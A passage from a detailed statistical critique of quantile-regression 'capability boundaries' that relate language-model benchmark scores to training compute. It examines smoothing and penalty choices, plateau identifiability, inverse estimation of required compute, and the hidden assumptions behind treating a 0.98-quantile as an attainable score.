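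The reanalysis also changed κ, and the table gives the largest resulting change in any of the six published scores at 10²⁴ FLOPs.

| κ | Standard deviation of the blur | Largest change from the fit at κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.181 | 0.300 |
| 25 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.036 | – |
| 200 | 0.009 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

Going from 200 to 1,000 changes little, so the fit at 1,000 is probably close to what the sharp loss would give. At least one published score is therefore nearly 0.04 away from the score under the sharp loss. The table doesn't give the direction of the changes, but based on the bias argument, the sharp loss would probably give lower scores.

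Zhang and colleagues concluded that κ has a mild effect. They tried values from 20 to 1,000 on BBH and MATH Level 5, fitted each curve to one period and measured its errors on the next. The errors changed little. They also split each period's models at random into two halves and used one half to select the settings that worked best for the other. This tuning usually selected a κ of 20 or 50 and made almost no difference to the errors in the following period. They argue that it is unnecessary because a curve with so few parameters is unlikely to overfit, and the main difficulty is that scores change from one period to the next.

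These results are compatible with a shift of 0.034 in a published score. Raising the curve by 0.034 adds only 0.034 × 0.02 = 0.0007 to the loss of each model below it, and changes the coverage only by the few models that the curve passes. The average error over hundreds of models can therefore stay nearly constant while the curve moves enough to matter to a developer. On GPQA, 0.034 would be about an eighth of the range of scores. The choice of κ seems safe enough for comparing periods, but it partly affects the second decimal of an attainable score, and the third decimal has little meaning.

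### The penalty on β

Zhang and colleagues add one more term to the objective. They write it as

sum of the losses of all models + λΩ(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters of the curve, Ω is a penalty on them, and λ = 0.001 sets its weight. They include the term mainly to keep the calculation numerically stable. The released code does something different, as the reanalysis found. It minimises the average loss plus λβ², where β is the parameter that multiplies z inside the formula of the S-shaped curve, y₀ + Lσ(a + βz).

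Replacing the sum with an average gives the penalty more weight relative to the loss. Multiplying the code's objective by the number of models turns the average back into a sum and makes the penalty 3,663 × 0.001 ≈ 3.7 times β², which is thousands of times stronger than in the printed formula. The next table shows the effect of different values of λ in the code's version.

| λ | β for BBH | Largest change in any score at 10²⁴ FLOPs |
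|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.759 | 0.024 |
| 0.0001 | 0.631 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 (used) | 0.366 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.227 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.014 |

The penalty used in the study reduces β for BBH from 1.76 to 0.37. Implementing the printed formula literally would give a penalty close to zero on this scale, so the results would probably be close to those in the first row, with at least one score about 0.02 away from the published value. According to the reanalysis, the penalty does more than stabilise the calculation.

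The steepest slope of the S-shaped curve is Lβ/4 per tenfold increase in compute, where L is the distance between the curve's floor and ceiling. β can therefore fall by a factor of nearly five with little change in that slope if L rises. With invented values of L, the steepest slope is 0.088 when β = 1.76 and L = 0.2, and 0.083 when β = 0.37 and L = 0.9. Over a limited range of compute budgets, a short, steep S can look much like the middle of a tall, gentle one, so the fit can compensate for a smaller β by changing the other parameters.

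That compensation has a limit, since L can't exceed 1. At λ = 1, the BBH curve rises by less than 0.002 over the whole range of the data. A curve this flat must be wrong at small budgets. The curve is already almost flat at λ = 0.1, which would explain why Zhang and colleagues found larger errors when they raised λ to that value. The estimated scores at 10²⁴ FLOPs still barely change, probably because many of the best models have budgets near that value, and those models also determine the height of a flat line. Agreement at this one budget is therefore weak evidence about the slope, which a developer would need to know before paying for ten times the compute.

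## The S-shaped curve and the alternatives it was tested against

At a budget with hundreds of models, the data largely determine the height of the boundary. Between such budgets, and beyond the last of them, the height also depends on the formula. Zhang and colleagues use

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz)

with β ≥ 0, 0 ≤ y₀ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ L ≤ 1 − y₀. As in the smooth loss, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1.

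The floor, y₀, is the attainable score with very little compute. L is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, so the ceiling is y₀ + L. A larger β makes the curve rise more steeply, and changing a shifts it left or right. The curve is steepest at z = −a/β, where it is halfway between the floor and the ceiling.

With the invented values y₀ = 0.05, L = 0.75, a = −48 and β = 2, the boundary reaches its halfway point of 0.43 at z = 24 (10²⁴ FLOPs). It is 0.14 at 10²³ FLOPs, 0.71 at 10²⁵ and 0.79 at 10²⁶. Starting from 10²³, the first two tenfold increases in compute each add 0.29, but the third adds only 0.08 because the boundary is already close to its ceiling of 0.80.

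The formula makes two assumptions. The first is that more compute never lowers the attainable score, since β can't be negative. This is hard to dispute if "attainable" means attainable within a compute budget, because a developer with 10²⁵ FLOPs could copy the best model made with 10²⁴ and leave the rest unused. But the data describe models built with a particular amount of compute, and a high-compute base model may be old or trained on poor text. Base models often score lower than ones trained with less compute, although Zhang and colleagues find that the upper edge of post-trained scores falls as compute rises much less often. Where it does fall, the fitted curve has to stay flat between the compute level with better scores and the one with worse scores.

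The second assumption is that the score levels off. Some levelling is unavoidable because no score can exceed 1. The formula also lets the curve level off below 1, which makes sense for a benchmark with faulty answer keys or questions that no amount of compute would help with. But the curve must be symmetric about its halfway point, so data that fix the floor and the lower half of the climb also fix the upper half, even if no model has reached it. Nothing about the benchmarks suggests that their scores should follow this symmetry.

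### The three rivals

Zhang and colleagues compared the sigmoid with three other kinds of curve.

The constant model predicts the same score for every compute budget. It is the sigmoid with β = 0, and it shows how well one can predict scores without using compute.

The step function divides the compute axis into bins and gives each bin its own constant. The program adds models to a bin in increasing order of their base models' compute until the bin has its target share, then starts another. It keeps models with the same compute together and merges any bin that is too small with a neighbour. The reanalysis aimed for ten bins of at least 30 models. Popular base models make that target hard to reach because all their derivatives must go in the same bin. Derivatives of Llama-3-8B make up 167 of the 436 counted models in the first period, almost enough for four bins. Unlike the sigmoid, the steps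 can go down as well as up. Their weakness is that a single outlier can raise the whole step when a bin is small.

The third rival is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at chosen points called knots. It starts from basis functions Iⱼ(z), none of which ever falls, and adds them up with weights wⱼ that can't be negative:

g(z) = a₀ + w₁I₁(z) + w₂I₂(z) + …

The boundary is then σ(g(z)), which keeps it between 0 and 1. Unlike the sigmoid, the spline can rise, level off and rise again. The version that Zhang and colleagues define in their appendix has no adjustable floor or ceiling, so it matches the sigmoid exactly only when y₀ = 0 and L = 1, although with enough knots it can come very close in other cases. They call the spline strictly more general than the sigmoid, which is not quite right for this version.

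### Eighteen comparisons

For each of the six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues fitted all four curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. With four periods, this gave three tests per benchmark, or 18 in all. Each test included only later models whose compute fell within the range of the earlier ones, so no test required extrapolating beyond that range.

They measured the average pinball loss and the calibration error. The calibration error is the absolute coverage error in each bin of compute (the share of models at or below the curve, minus 0.98), averaged over the bins. The table gives the means over the 18 comparisons.

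| Curve | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 4.12% | 3.60% |
| Steps | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 1.66% | 2.81% |
| Spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 1.83% | 2.41% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 1.84% | 2.21% |

Compute helps predict attainable scores. On later models, the sigmoid's loss is 21% lower than the constant's. This is a larger improvement than it seems, because much of the loss would remain even with a perfect boundary. For example, if every model were about 0.25 below the curve, the loss would be 0.00493.

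The reanalysis's anonymous author also checked that the gain didn't come merely from having more parameters to adjust. Shuffling the compute values among the models and refitting shrank the sigmoid's advantage over the constant within the same period from 0.00127 to 0.00018. So about six-sevenths of the advantage depends on matching models with their real compute.

The choice among the three curves that use compute matters much less. The step curve fits the period it was fitted to about as well as the spline does, but it does slightly worse on later models, possibly because some steps fit noise in the earlier period. The spline and the sigmoid have nearly the same loss on later models, 0.00492 and 0.00493. In the reanalysis's own version, the sigmoid has the slightly lower loss, 0.00492 compared with 0.00494 for the spline.

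On calibration, the remaining measure, the sigmoid leads by 0.20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues cite this lead, along with simplicity, as a reason to make the sigmoid their default. I don't think the lead is strong evidence for the sigmoid, partly because of how calibration error is measured. A boundary fixed at 1.00 for every budget would be useless, yet its calibration error would be exactly 2.00%, lower than the sigmoid's, because all models would lie at or below it and coverage would be 100% instead of 98%. A curve that is too high can add at most two points of error in any bin, while one that is too low can add far more, so the sigmoid might owe its lead to running slightly higher than the spline in a few places. Pinball loss does penalize the fixed boundary. If the models averaged 0.40, its loss would be 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's.

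The spline's result also depends on the number and placement of its knots. The published description doesn't give the number, but the released code places the knots by dividing the models by compute into three groups of roughly equal size. According to the reanalysis, the two curves are nearly tied, and using a different number of knots would change the spline's results by more than the gap between them.

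The 18 comparisons are also not independent, because all six benchmarks use the same models and the two middle periods serve for both fitting and testing. The averages give each comparison equal weight, however many models it contains. According to the reanalysis, weighting by the number of models changes the averages materially.

The better argument for the sigmoid is its simplicity. It has only four parameters, and within the range of the data it does about as well as a more flexible method. Zhang and colleagues found that the two methods gave largely similar curves for closed models as well.

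The comparison can't establish that scores level off. None of the alternatives was a straight line or any other curve that keeps rising at the same rate. The spline could have approximated one over the range of the data, but a tie with the spline shows only that assuming an S-shape does little harm within that range. The comparison included no test at larger compute budgets, so it would not have ruled out a curve that levels off while actual scores keep rising.

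### When the data stop before the plateau

The next table shows two sigmoids with a floor of zero. I chose their parameters so that both pass through 0.10 at z = 22 and 0.40 at z = 24.

| Log-compute, z | Ceiling of 0.60 | Ceiling of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| 22 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 23 | 0.232 | 0.216 |
| 24 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 25 | 0.518 | 0.602 |
| 26 | 0.571 | 0.753 |

Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOPs, the curves differ by at most 0.02, which is about the standard error of a single model's score on GPQA. A developer with data only up to 10²⁴ FLOPs would therefore struggle to choose between them, even though they differ by 0.18 at 10²⁶ FLOPs.

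Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, which is whether data can determine a parameter. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives an extreme case, a family of S-shaped curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Each curve grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, and then slows down. All four are therefore identical up to a height of 0.25, and even unlimited data from that stretch would not reveal the ceiling.

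Zhang and colleagues use a logistic curve as their sigmoid. It slows gradually from the start, so early data contain some information about the ceiling, though in practice it may be very little. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) examines logistic growth, where a population rises towards the maximum its environment can support. With data from only the early and middle stages, the ceiling was still identifiable, but its confidence region was extremely wide. This information also depends on assuming a logistic shape. If the true curve slows down in some other way, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many models are included.

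The same trouble appears with real benchmark scores. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with reinforcement learning. They fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line to its scores during training, against the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute. For the model trained on mathematics, the S-shaped curve explained 98.1% of the variation in scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and the straight line explained 98.2%. At higher compute, the line keeps rising at the same rate while the S-shaped curve flattens towards its ceiling. Which one better predicted scores from later in training varied by training run and benchmark.

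The ceilings that Cheng and colleagues fitted could also be sensitive to how they measured compute. For a model trained on mathematics and code, the ceiling on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench was 0.485 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they counted training steps. The logarithms of the two measures are almost linearly related in these runs. If the relation were exactly linear, switching measures would stretch and shift the curve horizontally without changing the ceiling. Other ceilings changed less, such as the mathematics-only model's ceiling on AIME 2025, which was 0.262 with GPU-hours and 0.259 with training steps. Each curve follows one model's average score during training rather than a quantile across thousands of models, but the difficulty of fitting a ceiling is the same.

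The leaderboard data span too little compute to show both the floor and the plateau of the S-curve fitted to BBH. Rising from 10% to 90% of the way between floor and ceiling takes 4.39/β units of log-compute. The fitted β for BBH is 0.37, so this rise takes about 12 units, a trillionfold increase in compute. The usable models span only 4.6 units, over which the curve can rise by at most 40% of the distance between floor and ceiling.

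Removing the penalty on β raises β to 1.76, and the same part of the climb then takes only 2.5 units, short enough to fit within the range of the data. The penalty barely changes the scores at 10²⁴ FLOPs, but it strongly affects where, if anywhere, the BBH curve levels off, so y₀ + L is not a measured limit on what models can score.

Error bars might not show that an estimated plateau is unreliable. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) describes a method that takes the response at the largest input as the plateau. When the data stopped while the curve was still rising, the method still reported a plateau with a narrow interval, and nothing in the fit indicated a problem. A separate check caught most of these cases. The sigmoid's ceiling isn't set to the last observation, so it won't necessarily fail in the same way, but an interval that assumes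 the S-shape is correct would not account for the chance that it's wrong.

### One component that rises with compute

Models that do well on one of the six benchmarks tend to do well on others, so the benchmarks don't provide six separate confirmations that attainable scores rise with compute. Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis to examine this overlap. The method replaces the six scores with six uncorrelated combinations of them. The first component is the weighted combination that varies most across models, the second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

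The first three components account for about 95% of the variance. Zhang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid boundary to each and found that only the first boundary rises clearly with compute, while the other two are almost flat. This pattern suggests that compute mainly improves a single underlying dimension of ability.

The flat boundaries are weaker evidence than they seem because the sigmoid can't decrease, so its best fit would also be flat if a component's upper edge fell as compute increased. A higher value on these components doesn't clearly mean a better model. If the first component gives positive weight to all six benchmarks, each later one must give negative weight to some of them, so a high value describes a lopsided model, such as one that follows instructions well for its level of knowledge. A flat boundary would then mean that the most lopsided models are about as lopsided at large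 compute budgets as at small ones.

Even so, the six curves largely reflect one trend, so their agreement is not six independent pieces of evidence for it. An error in the compute recorded for a popular base model would shift the models built on it sideways in all six plots. Each benchmark still needs its own curve because the benchmarks differ in how strongly they depend on the shared component and in the range of their scores. The components also don't show that one model can reach all six boundaries at once. For example, the top model on IFEval may rank first because of training that didn't improve its GPQA score.

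## Reading the curve: from budget to score and from target score to budget

A developer with 10²⁴ FLOPs can read an attainable score for each benchmark straight off the fitted curves. The table shows the estimates that Zhang and colleagues published, beside the median scores from the reanalysis's page *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy on MATH*. The last two columns rescale the scores so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect performance earns 1. (For BBH and MuSR this is approximate, because their subtasks have different numbers of options.)

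| Benchmark | Boundary (τ = 0.98) | Median (τ = 0.50) | Gap | Boundary, rescaled | Median, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.828 | 0.538 | 0.290 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| BBH | 0.700 | 0.551 | 0.149 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.539 | 0.206 | 0.333 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| GPQA | 0.424 | 0.315 | 0.109 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| MuSR | 0.535 | 0.420 | 0.115 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.155 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

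About half of the models with this much compute score below the median curve. A developer whose post-training is typical should therefore expect a score closer to the median than to the boundary. On MATH Level 5, that means solving about one problem in five rather than more than half.

The gap looks smallest on GPQA partly because guessing already scores 0.25. Of the 448 questions in the main set, guessing gets 112 right on average, the median model about 141, and a model on the boundary about 190. The boundary model beats chance by about 78 questions, compared with only about 29 for the median model.

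A competent team that cares about a benchmark will probably beat the median, but by how much matters a great deal. *Capability boundaries are estimated via smoothed pinball-loss quantile regression* reports refits at two quantiles between the median and the one used for the published curve. At least one of the six scores differs from its published value by 0.10 at τ = 0.90, and by 0.21 at τ = 0.75. These differences are almost certainly reductions, since a lower quantile gives a lower curve. A team that expects to finish in the top tenth of the field, rather than the top fiftieth that "attainable" presupposes, could therefore overestimate its score by ten points if it planned by the published curve.

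Both sets of figures pool all usable leaderboard models up to March 2025. Where scores at a given budget have risen over time, a pooled boundary will tend to be lower than one fitted only to the latest models. The MATH Level 5 estimate will probably go out of date fastest, because too many newer models exceeded the older mathematics boundary in all three tests in *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR*.

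### From a target score back to a budget

Often the developer has a target score and wants to know how much compute it would take to reach it. Zhang and colleagues suggest also using the boundaries to turn a target accuracy into a plausible range of compute. Statisticians call this inverse estimation, which means finding the point on the horizontal axis where the fitted curve reaches a given height.

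For the sigmoid boundary, the algebra is short. Start from the curve at the target score y:

y = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz)

Subtracting the floor and dividing by L gives

(y − y₀)/L = σ(a + βz)

The left side is the fraction of the way from floor to ceiling at which the target lies. Call it p. The function that undoes σ is the logit, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Applying it to both sides and solving for z gives

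z = [logit((y − y₀)/L) − a]/β

The curve gives a required budget only for targets strictly between the floor and the ceiling, and only if β is greater than zero. As the target approaches the ceiling, p approaches 1, so the logit and the required compute grow without limit. No budget on the curve reaches a target above the ceiling, while any budget reaches one below the floor.

An error in the height of the curve becomes an error in the budget. If the curve is off by a small amount δ, then

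error in z ≈ δ / slope

where the slope is the rise in score per tenfold increase in compute. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban (2014), in *investr*, describe a software package for inverse estimation and derive the standard error for a straight line in this way, by dividing the uncertainty in the response by the size of the slope. For the sigmoid, the slope at a target score y is

slope = β(y − y₀)(y₀ + L − y)/L

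The last bracket in the numerator is the distance left to the ceiling. Close to the ceiling, y − y₀ is almost L, so the slope is roughly β times that distance, and halving the distance doubles the error in z. Since z is a logarithm, doubling its error squares the factor by which the compute estimate could be wrong, so a factor of 2 becomes 4 and a factor of 5 becomes 25.

### An invented example

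Suppose a boundary has y₀ = 0.10, L = 0.60, a = −3 and β = 1.5. The ceiling is then 0.70. In this example z counts from 10²¹ FLOPs, as in the released code, so a budget of 10²⁴ is z = 3. (Counting from 1 FLOP instead would change a to −34.5 and leave the other parameters alone.)

At 10²⁴ FLOPs, a + βz = 1.5 and σ(1.5) = 0.818, so the attainable score is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.818 = 0.59.

A target score of 0.65 lies (0.65 − 0.10)/0.60 = 0.917 of the way from the floor of 0.10 to the ceiling of 0.70, and the logit of that fraction is 2.40. The required log-compute is (2.40 + 3)/1.5 = 3.60, which is 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Raising the score from 0.59 to 0.65 therefore takes four times the compute.

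The next table gives the required budget for four target scores and shows how that budget changes if the fitted curve is off by 0.02. If the true boundary is 0.02 above the fitted curve, the developer needs only the budget at which the fitted curve reaches the target minus 0.02. If it is 0.02 below, the developer needs the budget at which the fitted curve reaches the target plus 0.02.

| Target score | Budget from the fitted curve (FLOPs) | Slope | Factor from the error rule | Budget if the true boundary is 0.02 higher | Budget if it is 0.02 lower |
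|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 0.225 | 1.2 | 8.1 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 0.59 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.135 | 1.4 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.65 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.069 | 2.0 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.69 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.015 | 23 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | No finite budget |

The same small error in the score matters little halfway up the curve but makes the estimate unreliable near the top. At a target of 0.69, the rule gives a factor of 23 in either direction, for an upper limit of about 10²⁷ FLOPs. This is not a real limit, because if the true boundary is 0.02 lower, it levels off at 0.68 and no amount of compute reaches 0.69.

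The rule fails here because it approximates the curve with a straight line near the target. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban warn that the symmetric intervals it produces aren't always realistic for curves with horizontal asymptotes. The alternative is to draw an uncertainty band around the fitted curve and a horizontal line at the target. The interval's endpoints are where the line crosses the edges of the band. If the line crosses only one edge, the interval is unbounded on the other side.

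They apply both methods to the same kind of S-shaped curve, fitted to the weights of garden cress grown at seven concentrations of a farm chemical. From plants grown in three new soil samples, they estimate that the soil's concentration of the chemical was 2.26. The symmetric 95% interval runs from 1.69 to 2.84. The interval from the band runs from 1.77 to 2.97, so it extends further above the estimate than below it. Resampling the data also gave a lopsided spread of estimates, with the longer tail on the high side. When a developer estimates the compute budget for a target score, the high side corresponds to overspending.

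### How large the error is in practice

An error of 0.02 is modest for these boundaries. Either reducing the smoothing or removing the penalty on β would move at least one published score by more than that. Fitting the curves to a subset of models that uses a fifth of the evaluation budget moves them by 0.0215 on average, and by 0.044 on MATH Level 5, according to the reanalysis's page *A balanced I-optimal sampling design recovers near-full-data capability frontiers*.

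The BBH boundary, for example, has a fitted β of 0.366. Because its floor can't be below 0 or its ceiling above 1, its slope at a score y is at most βy(1 − y). At the estimated score of 0.70, the slope is at most 0.366 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.077 per tenfold increase in compute. An error of 0.02 in the score therefore changes the required compute by a factor of at least 1.8, and by more if the ceiling is below 1.

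The same limit on the slope sets the minimum increase in compute needed for a higher score. Going from 0.70 to 0.80 on BBH takes at least [logit(0.80) − logit(0.70)]/0.366 = 1.47 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 30 times as much. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOPs, the required budget is at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about three times the largest in the data.

Without the penalty, β rises to 1.759, and the minimum compute required falls from 30 times the original budget to about twice. The unpenalised curve could require much more than this minimum, and if it levels off below 0.80, no amount of compute would be enough. A developer who wants to estimate a budget from a target score should at least refit the curve with several penalties and check whether the estimate changes much.

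The error rule also assumes that the general shape of the curve is correct, which is a bigger risk beyond the data. Of the two nearly matching sigmoids, the one with a ceiling of 0.90 reaches a score of 0.55 at 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, while the one with a ceiling of 0.60 reaches it at 3.0 × 10²⁵, more than five times as much. Only the first gives a budget for a target of 0.65, because that score is above the other's ceiling.

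### Targets near the plateau

This is a problem for anyone who wants to estimate the compute needed to reach a capability threshold, a score chosen in advance to mark the point at which models can do something well enough to matter. A threshold for reliable performance is usually a high score, and high scores are often close to the plateau. Required-compute estimates are therefore most uncertain for the scores people are most likely to ask about. If an estimate says that models will need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to pass a threshold, the true requirement could be as little as a fifth of that, and there may be no upper limit, as with the target of 0.69.

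Laboratories that measure concentrations with S-shaped curves have the same problem and a sensible convention for it. *Aptamer-Based Multiplexed Proteomic Technology for Biomarker Discovery* notes that small changes in an assay's signal near its plateau can cause large changes in the calculated concentration. The relative error grows without limit as the concentration approaches zero. The researchers therefore set upper and lower limits of quantification at the concentrations where the standard deviation reaches 20% of the value.

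A similar rule would suit capability boundaries, though 20% is too strict. If the error in the invented boundary had a standard deviation of 0.02, the required compute would be uncertain by slightly more than 20% even at the steepest point, so no target would pass. Allowing uncertainty of a factor of 2 would admit targets between about 0.15 and 0.65. For higher targets, the estimate should give a minimum budget but no maximum.

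A curve can also be too flat to invert anywhere. Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to six benchmarks from the first version of the leaderboard, again in four periods. By the third period, more compute brought little or no gain on any of them except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other tests were too old or badly contaminated. For those tests, the curve can't give a useful estimate of the compute needed to reach a given score, however many models there are. In one example, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban invert a straight line whose slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 90% confidence region consists of everything below −282 and everything above 393.

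In the other direction, from budget to score, a shallow slope shrinks errors. In the invented example, mistakenly doubling the recorded compute changes the predicted score by about 0.04 near 10²⁴ FLOPs but by less than 0.005 where the curve reaches 0.69. If the plateau is real, a developer can predict a very large model's score quite accurately while having almost no idea how much compute that score requires.

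## The assumptions that turn a quantile into an attainable score

The boundary for MATH Level 5 passes through 0.539 at 10²⁴ FLOPs. This describes models that already exist: about 98% of those with that much pre-training compute should score 0.539 or less. Telling a developer that 0.539 is attainable takes four further assumptions:

- The developer's team can do what the best teams did.
- Compute limits the score, so the upper edge of the data shows the effect of compute and not of something that varies with it.
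- The models contain enough independent information to locate that edge.
- The developer's model will belong to the same population as the models in the data.

### A quantile is not a chance of success

Zhang and colleagues ask what performance a developer can expect to "achieve with high probability" after post-training, and later argue that a high quantile is the right estimate. Taken literally, the quoted phrase describes a low quantile. A model drawn at random has only a 2% chance of beating the true 0.98-quantile, but a 98% chance of reaching the 0.02-quantile, which is near the bottom of the data.

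If a share τ of models lies at or below the curve, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts beats it is 1 − τⁿ, which rises with n. The table also gives this chance for a coverage of 99.4%, because the published curves lie above that share of their own data on average.

| Independent attempts | Chance of beating the curve if it covers 98% | If it covers 99.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.6% |
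| 10 | 18% | 6% |
| 35 | 51% | 19% |
| 116 | 90% | 50% |
| 383 | over 99.9% | 90% |

An even chance therefore takes 35 attempts at the nominal coverage and 116 at the actual one.

This many attempts can take relatively little compute if the developer repeats only the post-training. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model 35 times on a billion tokens each takes 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 0.2% of the compute used to pre-train Llama-3-8B. But all 35 attempts would then share one base model and one team, so they wouldn't be independent.

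Suppose that 4% of teams have a recipe that beats the boundary half the time, and the other 96% never beat it. If every team submits one model, 2% of the models are above the boundary, as expected for a 0.98-quantile. More attempts help only the teams with the recipe, which have a 75% chance of beating the boundary within two attempts. The 0.98-quantile would be the same if every team had a 2% chance, so a developer can't use it to tell which situation applies.

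The estimated quantile is an attainable score only if good recipes produced the high scores and a team can find and copy those recipes. Zhang and colleagues come close to stating this assumption when they describe the boundary as the level that a "reasonably competitive pipeline" can reliably reach, perhaps with some tuning. But quantile regression doesn't test why some models score higher than others. If the top scores come from luck or private data, another team can't reproduce them by following the published method.

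The premise would be more convincing if the same recipes came near the boundary on several base models, or if unrelated teams came near it with the same method. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for how often either happened among the models near the boundary.

### When the upper edge isolates compute

Even a team that can copy the best recipes needs to know how much its score would rise with more compute. Estimating this from the slope of the boundary assumes that training compute limits the score a model can reach, however good its post-training is, and that more compute makes a high score possible but doesn't guarantee it.

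Ecologists have used upper quantiles for the same reason. Food may limit how many animals live in a place, but disease or predators can keep the number far below what the food would support. *A gentle introduction to quantile regression for ecologists* (Cade and Noon, 2003) explains that such unmeasured factors can leave little or no relationship between the measured factor and the mean response, while other parts of the distribution still show a useful one. According to *Estimating effects of limiting factors with regression quantiles* (Cade, Terrell and Schroeder, 1999), changes near the maximum give a better estimate of the measured factor's effect when it is what limits the response.

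For example, *Quantile Regression Models of Animal Habitat Relationships* (Cade, 2003) analysed the density of pronghorn, a North American grazing mammal, on 28 winter ranges, using shrub cover as a measure of available food. For each extra percentage point of cover, density rose by about 0.25 in the lowest third of quantiles and by 0.5 to 1.0 in the highest third. Ordinary regression gave 0.48, which would understate the effect of extra food where nothing else limits density. *Estimating risks to aquatic life using quantile regression* (Schmidt, Clements and Cade, 2012) found a similar pattern for metal pollution and mayflies, and concluded that metals limit the mayflies' potential density rather than their average density.

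Training compute limits the benchmark score a language model can reach, and a bad fine-tune can leave the model below that limit. A mean curve mixes the two effects, while an upper quantile should come closer to the score the compute allows.

Cade tested when this works by simulating populations of 10,000 observations with a measured factor X, between 0 and 50, and a hidden factor H, between 0 and 4,000. In one simulation the hidden factor did harm:

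Y = 1 + 0.41X − 0.0001XH + noise

In another it helped:

Y = 1 + 0.01X + 0.0001XH + noise

Cade then fitted straight lines to Y and X alone. When H did harm, the upper quantiles came closest to the true coefficient of X, 0.41, while ordinary regression gave 0.20. When H helped, the lower quantiles came closest to the true coefficient, 0.01, and the upper quantiles gave slopes that were far too steep. Cade concluded that choosing the right quantile requires knowledge from outside the data about how the factors interact.

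The two populations are identical apart from random variation. Replacing H with 4,000 − H turns the first formula into the second, so the same hidden factor appears once as harm and once as the absence of help. One "true" coefficient measures how much X adds when the hidden factor is most favourable, and the other measures how much X adds when it is least favourable.

The slope of a capability boundary describes how scores rise with compute under favourable conditions, so it is a reasonable guide for a team that can provide those conditions. A team without a strong teacher model, for example, may gain much less from extra compute than the boundary suggests if having a teacher helps large models more than small ones.

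A hidden factor that is correlated with compute causes a different error. In another of Cade's simulations, H did harm and also tended to rise with X (correlation 0.56), so the most favourable value of H at each X was 32X instead of zero. Without noise, the upper edge follows 1 + 0.41X − 0.0032X². Its slope falls from 0.41 at X = 0 to 0.09 at X = 50, even though the coefficient of X is 0.41 throughout. Someone who fitted an S-shaped curve to the upper edge of such data would probably find a plateau and wrongly attribute it to X.

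Post-training effort could be a hidden factor of this kind on the leaderboard. Llama-3-8B has 633 counted derivatives, while each of the four largest base models has between 24 and 26. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes almost nine times as much compute per token as fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter one, so fewer people can afford to experiment. When a small base model has had hundreds of attempts, later developers can also build on the best earlier ones.

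The small number of attempts can make the estimate too low even if each attempt is just as good. There is a 59% chance (0.98²⁶) that all 26 derivatives of a base model score at or below the true 0.98-quantile. Pooling with other budgets helps, but less at the upper end of the range, where there are few models. The estimated boundary could therefore flatten at large budgets because people had made fewer attempts there, even if compute was still raising the attainable score.

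The bias could also go the other way. Large base models might get fewer but better-funded attempts, with more careful data and more reinforcement learning. The boundary would then be too steep, because some of the improvement attributed to compute would come from the extra funding. The data contain no measure of effort that could separate the two effects.

Adding a proxy for a missing factor may not remove the bias that the factor causes. Cade, Noon and Flather (2005), in *Quantile regression reveals hidden bias and uncertainty in habitat models*, simulated a hidden factor that varied across a landscape and used map coordinates as a proxy for it, but substantial bias remained. A better check for language models would be to compare models of several sizes that one team post-trained with the same recipe and similar care.

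### Thousands of models from a few dozen bases

Models derived from the same base model form a statistical cluster. They inherit the base model's strengths and weaknesses, so each one adds less evidence about the boundary than an unrelated model would.

The precision of a boundary depends on whether models from the same base tend to land above it together. Let ρ be the correlation between two such models in whether they exceed the curve, and let m be the number of derivatives of each base. Compared with independent models, the variance of the share above the curve is larger by a factor of

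1 + ρ(M − 1), where M = Σm² / Σm

M is the average cluster size, averaged over models rather than over bases. For the 26 bases that Zhang and colleagues counted, M is about 275. Dividing the 2,694 models by the factor gives an effective sample size, the number of independent models that would be equally informative. The values of ρ in the table are invented.

| ρ | If one derivative is above the curve, chance that another from the same base is too | Effective number of models | 2% of that number |
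|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2,694 | 54 |
| 0.01 | 3.0% | about 720 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | about 180 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 11.8% | about 95 | 2 |

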